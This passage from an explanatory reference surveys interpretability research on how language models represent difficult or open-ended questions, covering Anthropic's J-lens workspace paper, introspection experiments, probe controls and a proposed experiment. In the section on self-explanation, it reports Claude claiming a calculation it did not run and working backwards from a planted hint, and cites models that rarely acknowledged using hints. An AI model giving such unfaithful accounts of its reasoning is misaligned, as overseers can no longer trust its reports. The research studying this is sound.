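Dickerson and colleagues studied only outputs, so their results don't show whether these models process difficult choices differently from easy ones. A conflict inside the model may not be visible in its output. When a model chooses between the tokens "A" and "B", their relative probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 30 and 26 give "A" the same probability as scores of 4 and 0, about 98%. Strong considerations on both sides could largely cancel out before the final layer and leave a small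 but decisive lead. On the medical questions, activations differed sharply where output measures barely did, but nobody knows whether that also happens with the kidney choices.

Expressed indecision would also be weak evidence of conflict, because a model can learn to give undecided answers without learning when people are undecided. The researchers trained four open-weight models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, some of whom had flipped the coin instead of choosing. The trained models flipped it much more often, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

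### Open-ended questions compared with routine ones

None of these studies compares open-ended questions with routine ones of the same topic and length, and none varies only the number of considerations that bear on a question. They therefore don't test whether a model processes the clinic question differently from a routine question about clinics.

Questions labeled "open-ended" can still have settled answers. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) reports that a probe predicted a model's correctness on open-ended questions with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. These questions come from TriviaQA and have known answers. They are open-ended only because the model writes its answer instead of choosing from a list, so the result is evidence about difficulty. The open-ended image requests that Zhu and colleagues tested are closer to questions without a settled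 answer, but those results concern the grades of answers, not whether reasonable people could differ.

The dilemma probes come closest to this question in subject matter, and the paired medical questions come closest in design. A study combining the two would use two versions of a decision, one contested and one obvious, that are otherwise as similar as possible. Jin and colleagues' sparsity tests with conflicting statements and extra answer options are less relevant, because the questions still had a right answer.

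A prompt that lists five considerations is longer than one that lists two, so comparing them fairly would require padding the shorter list with irrelevant facts. The number of considerations in the prompt also may not match the number that the model represents. A model could represent the distance to the next hospital even though the clinic question doesn't mention it, or fail to represent a consideration that the prompt spells out. Counting the considerations that are active at once therefore requires a way to identify them in the hidden states.

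## Do some tasks depend on internal representations that others can do without?

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, two-step inference and sonnet writing depend heavily on a small set of internal representations. When researchers delete the most active of these, the model can still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A task's difficulty doesn't determine whether it depends on these representations, and nobody can yet predict reliably whether a new task will.

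The evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Anthropic, so they could examine Claude's internal states. They looked for representations that Claude could put into words, even when it wasn't about to say them.

### From a small push to a list of words

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the hidden state h_l of one token at layer l. Changing this state slightly alters the final hidden state of the same token and, through attention, those of later tokens. For very small changes the effect is proportional to the change, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. The researchers calculated this matrix throughout 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and took the average:

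J_l = average of (change in a final hidden state) / (change in h_l)

The average covers all the texts, every token where one could make the change, and every token from there on. Multiplying J_l by W, the matrix that turns final hidden states into token scores, gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

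Averaging filters out effects that occur only in particular texts. Suppose a push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in one text about webs, but has no effect in 999 other texts. Its average effect is 0.001. A push in another direction raises the score by 0.2 in every text, so its average effect is 0.2, and that direction is much closer to a general disposition to say the word.

To read a hidden state, the researchers calculate

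softmax(W × Norm(J_l × h_l))

and list the highest-scoring tokens. Leaving out J_l gives the logit lens, which works less well in earlier layers. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, so combining enough of these vectors could produce almost any hidden state. The J-space therefore includes only weighted sums of a few of them, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "ant", and the limit is one vector. The state (3, 1) is then outside the J-space. The nearest point in the J-space, (3, 0), is the state's J-space component, and (0, 1) is the remainder.

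In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. It carries recognisable content from a little over a third of the way up the layers until shortly before the end. In the final layers, the lens mostly shows the next token.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly a hidden state pointed along two J-lens vectors, then exchanged the two values and left the rest of the state unchanged. For example, values of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" would become 1 and 5. Swapping "spider" and "ant" this way changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

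The researchers repeated the test on 50 prompts that require one unstated intermediate concept. The swap produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model then computed the answer from the swapped concept, and that the effect wasn't just due to the vector for "spider" already containing some of "8".

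A further experiment compared the J-space with the rest of the model's activations. The researchers represented each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states over different prompts that imply it, without using the J-lens, and then split the average into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended for 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so for 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

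A property that a probe detects easily may be nearly absent from the J-space. In one test, sentences in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The same could be true of difficulty, so it would be worth checking whether words such as "hard" or "unsure" enter the J-space on problems that a difficulty probe rates as hard.

### One fact used in two ways

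Tasks that rely on the same fact separate flexible from automatic processing most clearly. Gurnee and colleagues used eight short passages whose language is obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question.

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
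| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all of these tasks, but the model relied on it only to name the language or to draw a further inference. Seeing a concept in the J-space therefore doesn't prove that the current task uses it. The swap did not change the passage, so the model could presumably still get the language directly from it when continuing the text.

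In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with regular line breaks, which requires keeping track of the number of characters in a line. When the model was only continuing the text, almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens, but it still broke the lines in roughly the right places. When asked for the line's length, it answered 46, and numbers did appear in the J-lens. Swapping the representations of numbers in the forties for those of numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65.

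The researchers also asked for the first letter of the number. The model answered "F", for forty-six, and the swap changed this to "S". Numbers appeared in the J-lens even more often here than when the model had to state the length, although the answer contained no number. Across 11 passages, the same swap had no effect on where the model broke lines, which is unsurprising because the J-space held hardly any numbers to swap. It is more informative that the count enters the J-space when the model has to report it or compute with it.

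A single calculation can also happen partly inside the J-space and partly outside it. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively higher layers. Swapping 21 or 42 for another number changes the answer accordingly. Swapping 4 or 17 has almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result entering it. The routine sum 27 + 15 may barely need the J-space for the same reason.

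### Fourteen tasks with the J-space suppressed

To test a wider range of abilities, the researchers removed the part of the hidden state along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token. This ablation had light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers. They left in the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those might simply have prevented the model from saying its answer.

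| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA) |
| Falls well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step inference, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, trivia questions without options (TriviaQA), translation, summarisation, sonnets |
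| Much smaller loss with written reasoning than without | GSM8K word problems, in two versions |

On ordinary text, the ablation changed far fewer predictions than it did in two-step inference. The predictions that did change often depended on inferring something unstated, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name. In those cases, the model continued fluently with something plausible but generic.

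Gurnee and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to where the model stores intermediate values. If it has to answer at once, it must hold them in its activations. If it can write "4 + 17 = 21", the 21 becomes part of the text and every later token can attend to it, so each written step requires less silent inference.

Part of the protection from written reasoning may also arise because the ablation spares the model's ten most likely next tokens. When the model is about to write "21", that number is probably among those ten, but when the model answers at once, 21 is an unspoken intermediate result that the ablation can remove. Removing the intermediate results during written reasoning as well would show how much this exemption matters.

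The uneven pattern is evidence against general damage to the model, which should have lowered MMLU scores too. But errors can build up more in longer answers, so sonnets and summaries may be sensitive to any disturbance. The researchers compared the ablation with removing random directions, but only on two-step prompts and ordinary text. Running this control on all fourteen tasks would distinguish between the two explanations.

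### Why the split isn't one of difficulty

Two-step questions like the one about the spider are easy for people, and the intact model got nearly all of them right, but heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Its score on MMLU, which includes university-level questions, barely changed. This suggests that difficulty alone doesn't determine how much a task depends on the J-space. Even for the same GSM8K problems, that dependence varies with whether the model can write out its reasoning.

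Even two questions about the same sentence can differ in whether they depend on a particular internal representation. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and removed "France" from the early part of the J-space's layers. The model could still name the country the sentence describes, but when asked to name a country it does not describe, the model said "France" about five times as often as it did without the removal. Across 63 such items, the model needed the representation to avoid the obvious answer but not to give it.

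Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space. This is too broad, since Claude could still handle some demanding tests. The tasks it did worse on all seem to require inferring something unstated and then using it in a further step or in what the model writes.

The form of the answer may also explain the difference. The five tasks on which performance held up require the model to select, classify or copy, while the seven on which it dropped mostly require it to produce an answer. For example, MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but only MMLU supplies answer options. Removing the options from MMLU and adding some to the two-step questions would test this explanation. Form can't explain everything, though, because in the language experiment the model still produced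 whole passages of Spanish, while its one-word answer changed to "French".

The account of Gurnee and colleagues implies that ablation should reduce Sonnet 4.5's performance on the olympiad problem more when the model has to answer immediately than when it can write out its reasoning. The problem's difficulty would matter only to the extent that harder problems tend to require more unstated steps.

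### The comparison with a human workspace

The paper interprets these results through global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work largely separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can access. The J-space resembles such a workspace because many parts of the model can use its contents. One edit from "France" to "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The next layer's MLP also amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

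Anthropic published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, regard the J-space as an analogue of the human workspace but list some differences. In the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and more or less completely, which they call ignition, and in their first draft they objected that the paper hadn't shown this. They also thought 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory.

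In response, the researchers ran new experiments in which they blended the input vectors of two country names in different proportions and put the mixture into ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the hidden state reflected the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a transition to all-or-none representation, but the rest of the activations eventually made the same transition, so it isn't unique to the J-space.

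When the model was given lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at a time, or one to two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that capacity is limited, though perhaps not in the same way as in people.

Other critics doubt the comparison itself. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises objections by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argues that Gurnee and colleagues drop most of the theory's requirements except those that naturally come with being able to report something. He also points out that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and that they chose the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the data. Gurnee and colleagues largely concede these last two points, but swaps along J-lens vectors changed answers substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens vectors.

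These disputes are more about the name than about the split between tasks, which would exist even if the J-space were nothing like a human workspace. Anthropic says the findings don't show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything.

### An approximate lens

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts the vocabulary can express in a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". An extension for longer words averages hidden states from passages that lead up to each word. With it, the researchers could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the original lens couldn't do. But the extension sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the intermediate concepts.

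The lens also describes an average, linear effect, so it may miss concepts that the model represents differently in a particular context. Edits like the one from "France" to "China" worked in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong vectors for them. So a task that the model can still do after ablation might depend on workspace content that the lens can't find. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so it could list "dog", "bites" and "man" without showing which one bit the other.

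Outside researchers can check the method on open models. According to the introduction to the external commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. *JLence*, an independent project, reimplemented the lens on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and checked its calculations against the effects of small, direct changes to the activations. *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on an open model.

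A correct calculation doesn't by itself confirm the interpretation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-space captures something significant, but warns that after-the-fact analysis is easy to overinterpret. For the question of how tasks differ, the fourteen-task ablation is the result most worth repeating on several open models.

### What this predicts for open-ended questions

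Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space. But their account suggests that a model without its J-space might still write fluent paragraphs about the clinic question, because the topic is familiar. It should do worse at connecting the recommendation to facts it has to infer, such as that a long drive to the next hospital makes local emergency care more valuable. Their account doesn't imply that the lack of a settled answer matters in itself.

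In the paper's closest tests, ablating the J-space made sonnets much worse but only slightly lowered the quality of short stories, as graded by another Claude model. These results don't show that stories depend on the J-space less than sonnets do, because the story ablation covered only the first third of the J-space's working layers. The stories were a control for an experiment on how models describe experiences, and wider ablation tended to make the answers in that experiment incoherent.

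Another experiment used choices with no generally accepted answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The researchers identified Sonnet 4.5's preference, then began its reply with the option it had rejected. Right after that option, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, much more so than when the reply began with the preferred option or a factual mistake. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. When the reply began with a factual mistake or a choice that obviously didn't suit the person described, the model argued for that opening only 3% of the time.

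A model can therefore show an internal sign of conflict even when its answer is undisputed, as may also have happened with the kidney choices. But this conflict is between the model's preference and words someone else put into its reply. It doesn't show that animal welfare and food prices competed while the model made its original choice. The researchers also didn't test whether removing "BUT" would change what the model wrote next.

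The J-lens could help identify the considerations active in such a choice, but counting words would be a misleading way to count considerations. After the model had read only a few names from a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 were in its J-space. In the clinic question, "ambulance", "surgeon" and "hospital" might likewise all belong to one consideration.

Whether several considerations can be present together may depend on what the model does with them. When the researchers asked it to keep two topics in mind while copying a sentence, both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. A topic and the answer to a silent calculation appeared together 9% of the time, compared with the 29% expected by chance. If weighing emergency care against prevention is more like calculation than like keeping two topics in mind, the considerations might appear at different tokens, and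 reading the J-space only at the last token would miss some of them.

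## How can a difference be shown without asking the model?

Researchers can show a difference by changing one feature of a question at a time, measuring the hidden states, and checking that the result holds on new topics and in several models. This takes far more work than asking the model how it handled the question, but the model's account can be wrong even for simple arithmetic, and the experiments that found accurate accounts mostly cover artificial situations.

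### How Claude explains a sum

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Circuit tracing showed paths working in parallel, with one estimating the size of the total and another working out its last digit. A total near 92 that ends in 5 must be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1.

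Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them. That training doesn't force Claude's explanation to match its method. Claude may also have taken the question as a request to justify its answer, which the schoolbook method does. And circuit tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, so it could have missed a path that resembles carrying. Even so, anyone who relied on Claude's explanation would probably misunderstand how it processes the routine sum 27 + 15.

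In another example from Anthropic, Claude had to find the cosine of a large number. It claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. The missing trace is weaker evidence, again because the method misses so much. But when the prompt contained a hint about the answer, the researchers could see Claude working backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports a similar pattern in written reasoning, where models used hints planted in their prompts but acknowledged this in only a minority of cases.

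### Reports of experience

A model may also say that a question feels difficult or that it is torn. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested how such language depends on the J-space, the set of representations that dispose a model to say particular words. The researchers asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness with the J-space ablated in the first third of their working layers. Another language model then graded how experiential the replies were.

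The scores fell sharply in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a detached, mechanical style. Control changes of the same size left the scores near normal, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the drop.

The same thing happened when the models described other people's experiences. In one prompt, a person had just opened a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. Without the J-space vectors, the descriptions were still detailed but read more like logs of events. Experiential language also became rarer in the short stories used as a control.

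These descriptions therefore depend on something inside the model, but the dependence isn't specific to self-descriptions. If Claude writes that the clinic question feels like a painful choice, it may be using the same representations it would use to describe a fictional mayor's feelings.

The J-space also seems to limit what a model can report. When the researchers split the representation of a concept into two parts, the J-space part held 6% to 7% of the variance. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item and name it. When the researchers replaced the J-space part of that item's representation with another item's, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder had this effect in 5% of trials. A probe might therefore detect a question's difficulty from activity that the model can't report.

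### When reports track internal states

To check a model's report about its internal state, researchers need to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore added a vector for a known concept to Claude's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To get the vector for "dust", he recorded the hidden state just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words.

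A trial counted as a success only if the model detected the injection before writing the concept word and identified the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting a thought. The injected vectors didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

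Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report on its internal state must be accurate, must depend on that state, and must not be inferred from the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the state internally as its own, rather than simply voice it. His experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

Most trials failed. In one, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected a concept and named it correctly, not its remarks about how the thought felt.

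Several studies support parts of this result:

- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept. Wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple".
- *Latent Introspection* (2026) stops the injection before asking about it, and the model answers with a number from a freshly shuffled list of concepts. The answers still carry information about which concept it was, which an urge to say a particular word wouldn't explain.
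- Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when models acted as the assistants they had been trained to be.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could detect changes to their own computation, and found no such ability. He altered hidden states, attention heads or sparse-autoencoder features, asked the models whether their computation had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham runs in which he had changed nothing. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC for telling altered runs from sham runs was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

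For a yes-or-no report, the AUROC depends on the share of altered runs that the model reports (H) and the share of sham runs that it reports by mistake (F):

AUROC = 1/2 + (H − F)/2

A model that always answers "yes" has a hit rate (H) and a false-alarm rate (F) of 1, and scores 0.5. Opus 4.1's 20% success rate with no false alarms corresponds to a score of at least 0.60. The two studies used different models and interventions, so they don't contradict each other. Opus 4.1 was far more capable than the models Ferrara tested, but even it usually failed to report the injection.

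Ferrara's models contained information about the alterations. In two of them, a linear probe detected the alterations with accuracies of 75% and 96%. A model trained specifically to report alterations did so almost perfectly, so the test could register accurate reports. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration and separated real from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Asking about confidence may therefore reveal a difference that a yes-or-no question misses.

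Models may be better at predicting what they will do. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without reasoning in writing, what they would choose in ethical dilemmas, and compared the predictions with the choices the models made after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions matched those choices better than its immediate answers did. Across four tasks, models also generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did.

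Still, asking for a prediction may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. In Qwen3-32B, the prediction prompt spread attention more widely over the text, which would fit this explanation. Correctly predicting a choice also doesn't show that the model can describe how it reached that choice.

Some evidence also counts against privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test of grammatical judgements in which models' stated opinions matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. None of these experiments tested whether a model can report that it processed an open-ended question differently from a settled one.

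### Controls and the errors they prevent

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Matching questions for length, topic, format and vocabulary | Mistaking a difference in the text for a difference in difficulty, novelty or openness |
| Comparing the probe with a surface baseline | Crediting the hidden states with information that word counts already provide |
| Training probes on random labels | Mistaking the probe's own ability to learn patterns for a property of the model |
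| Choosing the layer without looking at the test questions | Reporting a layer that did well by luck |
| Testing on new topics | Mistaking a peculiarity of one dataset for a general property |
| Repeating the experiment in several models | Mistaking a peculiarity of one model for a general property |
| Intervening on the hidden states | Assuming that the model uses whatever a probe can read |

Matching is better than correcting for differences afterwards, because a correction covers only the features that researchers think to measure. Di Cicco shows a workable way to choose the layer. In each of 50 random splits of his programming tasks, he chose the layer using only the training tasks, then ran the probe once on the test tasks. He chose layer 30 in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13. Neighbouring layers performed about equally well, so the exact layer does not matter much.

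Random labels need more explanation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes that identify properties of words, such as parts of speech. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it, so "clinic" might always be a verb and "grant" always an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The difference between its two scores is its selectivity:

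selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Suppose one probe scores 96% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, while another scores 94% and 60%. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, is 6 points for the first probe and 34 for the second, so the second probe's score on the real labels is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

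Two papers criticise selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

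The method also needs adapting for whole questions. If each question is labelled at random, a probe can't learn anything from the training labels that helps it predict the label of a new question, so the control probe would score about 50% on the test questions however flexible it was. The control has to preserve a pattern that the real probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that pattern is position, because hidden states at some positions lead to success more often than others. The researchers shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual questions. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the controls by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of difficulty could likewise shuffle labels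 within each topic.

Interventions need controls as well. A common control is to add a random vector of the same length, but vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. Ferrara therefore proposes using random changes that disrupt the model as much as the intervention does, though he fully achieved this in only one of his eight models. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information encoded there, because the same information may also lie along other directions. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe after the ablation.

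### Probes that transfer but disagree

A probe that succeeds on new data may not be detecting the same thing there. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions, such as "Who would ever agree with this?", from requests for information. They used two datasets, one with 4,997 questions from Twitter and the other with 971 from Reddit. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one dataset reached AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other.

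The researchers then ranked the same questions with a probe from each dataset and compared the top fifths of the two rankings:

overlap = (questions in both lists) / (questions in at least one list)

The overlap was often below 0.2. Two lists of 100 questions with an overlap of 0.2 share about 33 questions (33/167 ≈ 0.2). Random lists would share about 20, for an overlap of 0.11. The lists therefore overlapped somewhat more than they would by chance, but the probes often ranked different questions as the most rhetorical. The cosine similarity of the probes' directions was only about 0.2 to 0.4.

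Yao and colleagues compared the Reddit paragraphs that each probe ranked highest. The Reddit probe favoured long arguments organised around rhetorical questions. The Twitter probe favoured short expressions such as "Wait, what?", and its second-ranked paragraph contained genuine requests for information. The researchers conclude that the models represent several aspects of rhetorical questions rather than a single property.

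Even when trained on the same data, different types of probe disagreed on the Reddit questions, with an overlap of only about 0.25 among their top-ranked examples. Length may also play a part, since the top 1% of paragraphs averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit probe and 126 for the Twitter probe, while the average Reddit paragraph had about 59.

A probe for open-ended questions could mislead in the same way. It might work on both hospital dilemmas and school budgets by detecting emotional language in one and lists of options in the other. Besides reporting the AUROC, researchers should therefore compare rankings and read the highest-ranked questions.

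### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is this reference's own proposal. It starts with the clinic question: "A town with one clinic has received a grant. Should it spend the money on emergency care or on prevention?" One version adds a fact that settles the question, and another adds a fact of equal length that doesn't.

| Version | Easier added fact | Harder added fact |
|---|---|---|
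| Settled | The grant excludes spending on emergency care. | The grant excludes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. |
| Still open | The leaflet features advice on emergency care. | The leaflet features whichever option comes first in the alphabet. |

Comparing the original question, which has no added fact, with the still-open versions shows the effect of adding a sentence. A measure that reflects openness should be similar for the original and the still-open versions but different for the settled ones.

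Both easier facts have seven words and name the same option, so neither length nor the mention of emergency care identifies the settled version. The words "grant" and "leaflet" would still identify it if every question used them this way, so in other questions a leaflet should contain the decisive rule and a grant should contain the irrelevant detail. The facts should also favour each option equally often, so that no answer is correlated with being settled.

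The harder facts separate openness from difficulty. The grant's alphabetical rule excludes emergency care, but the model has to work this out. Researchers should confirm that the model fails more often with the harder rule, and use a longer deduction if it doesn't. Comparing easier and harder facts is most informative in the settled versions, because only those have a success rate.

To vary familiarity, each prompt could open with a definition of either a real word or an invented one. "A clinic is a place where doctors treat patients" would become "A brosk is a place where doctors treat patients", and the question would be about a town with one brosk. This tests unfamiliar wording, but not unfamiliar facts or combinations of steps. The invented word may have more tokens than the real one, so the familiar version might need padding to match its length.

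Each question would have an original version, two settled versions and two still-open versions. Writing each version in both familiar and unfamiliar wording would give ten prompts per question, so 300 questions from ten topics, such as health, schools and transport, would give 3,000 prompts. Several people should check that the settled versions have one answer and that the others don't. The labels would then come from how the questions were constructed and from human judgement, not from the model being tested.

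Before running the model, researchers should write down which token they will read, how they will choose the layer, and which measures they will calculate. Reasonable choices are a linear probe and the sparsity of the hidden state, both at the last prompt token, and the settling depth of the first answer token. The model should answer with the letter A or B, and the order of the options should vary at random.

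Each topic then serves as the test set once, while the researchers use the other nine to train the probe and choose the layer. The main result is how often the probe rates the still-open version of a question as more open than its settled counterpart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, and with 300 independent pairs it would stay within about six percentage points of that in 95% of experiments. Because questions on one topic resemble each other, the researchers should also report each topic separately. They should run a word-count baseline on the same pairs, and a control probe trained after swapping the two labels in randomly chosen pairs.

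### Results for and against each claim

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations differ in a way related to openness | The settled and still-open versions are further apart than two rewordings of the still-open version | They are no further apart than the rewordings |
| A probe can read openness | The probe beats word counts on new topics and still identifies settled questions when they are hard or unfamiliar | It fails on new topics, only matches word counts, or mistakes hard questions for open ones |
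| The processing changes | Settling depth or sparsity shifts in the same direction across topics and models | The shift disappears when the coming answer is equally likely, or any added sentence causes it |
| The model uses the information | Changing the activation along the probe's direction changes whether the model weighs both options | Equally disruptive random changes have the same effect |

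Any two prompts produce different activations, so a difference alone is not enough to satisfy the first row. The third row requires a control that the sparsity results lacked, which is to compare pairs of prompts where the model is about to give the same letter with about the same probability.

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers could take the value along the probe's direction from the still-open version of a question and insert it while the model processes the settled version. That value occurs in normal use, unlike one produced by a very large push. The model should then write a full reply instead of a single answer letter, and graders who don't know about the change should judge whether the reply weighs both options. A change in the opening words alone wouldn't be enough evidence.

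The opposite change, moving a still-open question towards "settled", should make the model more decisive without favouring either option, since no fact in the prompt decides between them. If the change consistently produces "prevention", the direction probably encodes that answer rather than whether the question is open.

A failure to find a difference counts against a claim only if the experiment could have detected one. Researchers should decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the true difference is smaller, as Ferrara did for self-reports. They should also run the same analysis on a difference they know exists, such as the one between prompts in different languages.

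Positive results would at first apply to questions settled by a rule. A fact can also settle a question by outweighing everything else, such as when a hospital with plenty of spare beds stands next to the clinic. Training a probe on questions settled by a rule and testing it on questions settled by a fact would show whether it detects more than prohibitions.

### Comparing the model's report with the measurements

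Researchers should ask for the model's own view only after these measurements, and in a separate conversation, because asking earlier could change what they are trying to measure. In Sonnet 4.5, for example, the word "adjective" entered the J-space when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech, but not when it only had to predict the word.

The model could rate from 0 to 100 how settled each question is and how confident it is in that rating. Its ratings could agree with the probe without any introspection, because both could reflect only the question's text. A second model should therefore read the same questions and predict the first model's probe scores. If the first model's ratings match its probe scores no better than the second model's predictions do, there is no evidence that the first model has privileged access to its own internal state. This test follows a comparison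 that Naphade and colleagues made for behaviour.

A stricter test changes the hidden states while keeping the text the same. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) varies where in a fixed text it makes the change, then checks whether the model's report changes accordingly. In the clinic experiment, researchers could shift the hidden states for a question towards "open" or "settled", stop the intervention, and then ask the model for a rating. Sham runs would show how much the ratings vary without a change.

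If the model's answer describes the clinic question as settled but the probe classifies it as open, either could be wrong. The probe may have learned something other than openness, or the model's answer may reflect a common opinion about health budgets. Intervening on the model's activations along the probe's direction can help decide between these explanations, but changing the labels to match the model's rating would make the comparison circular.
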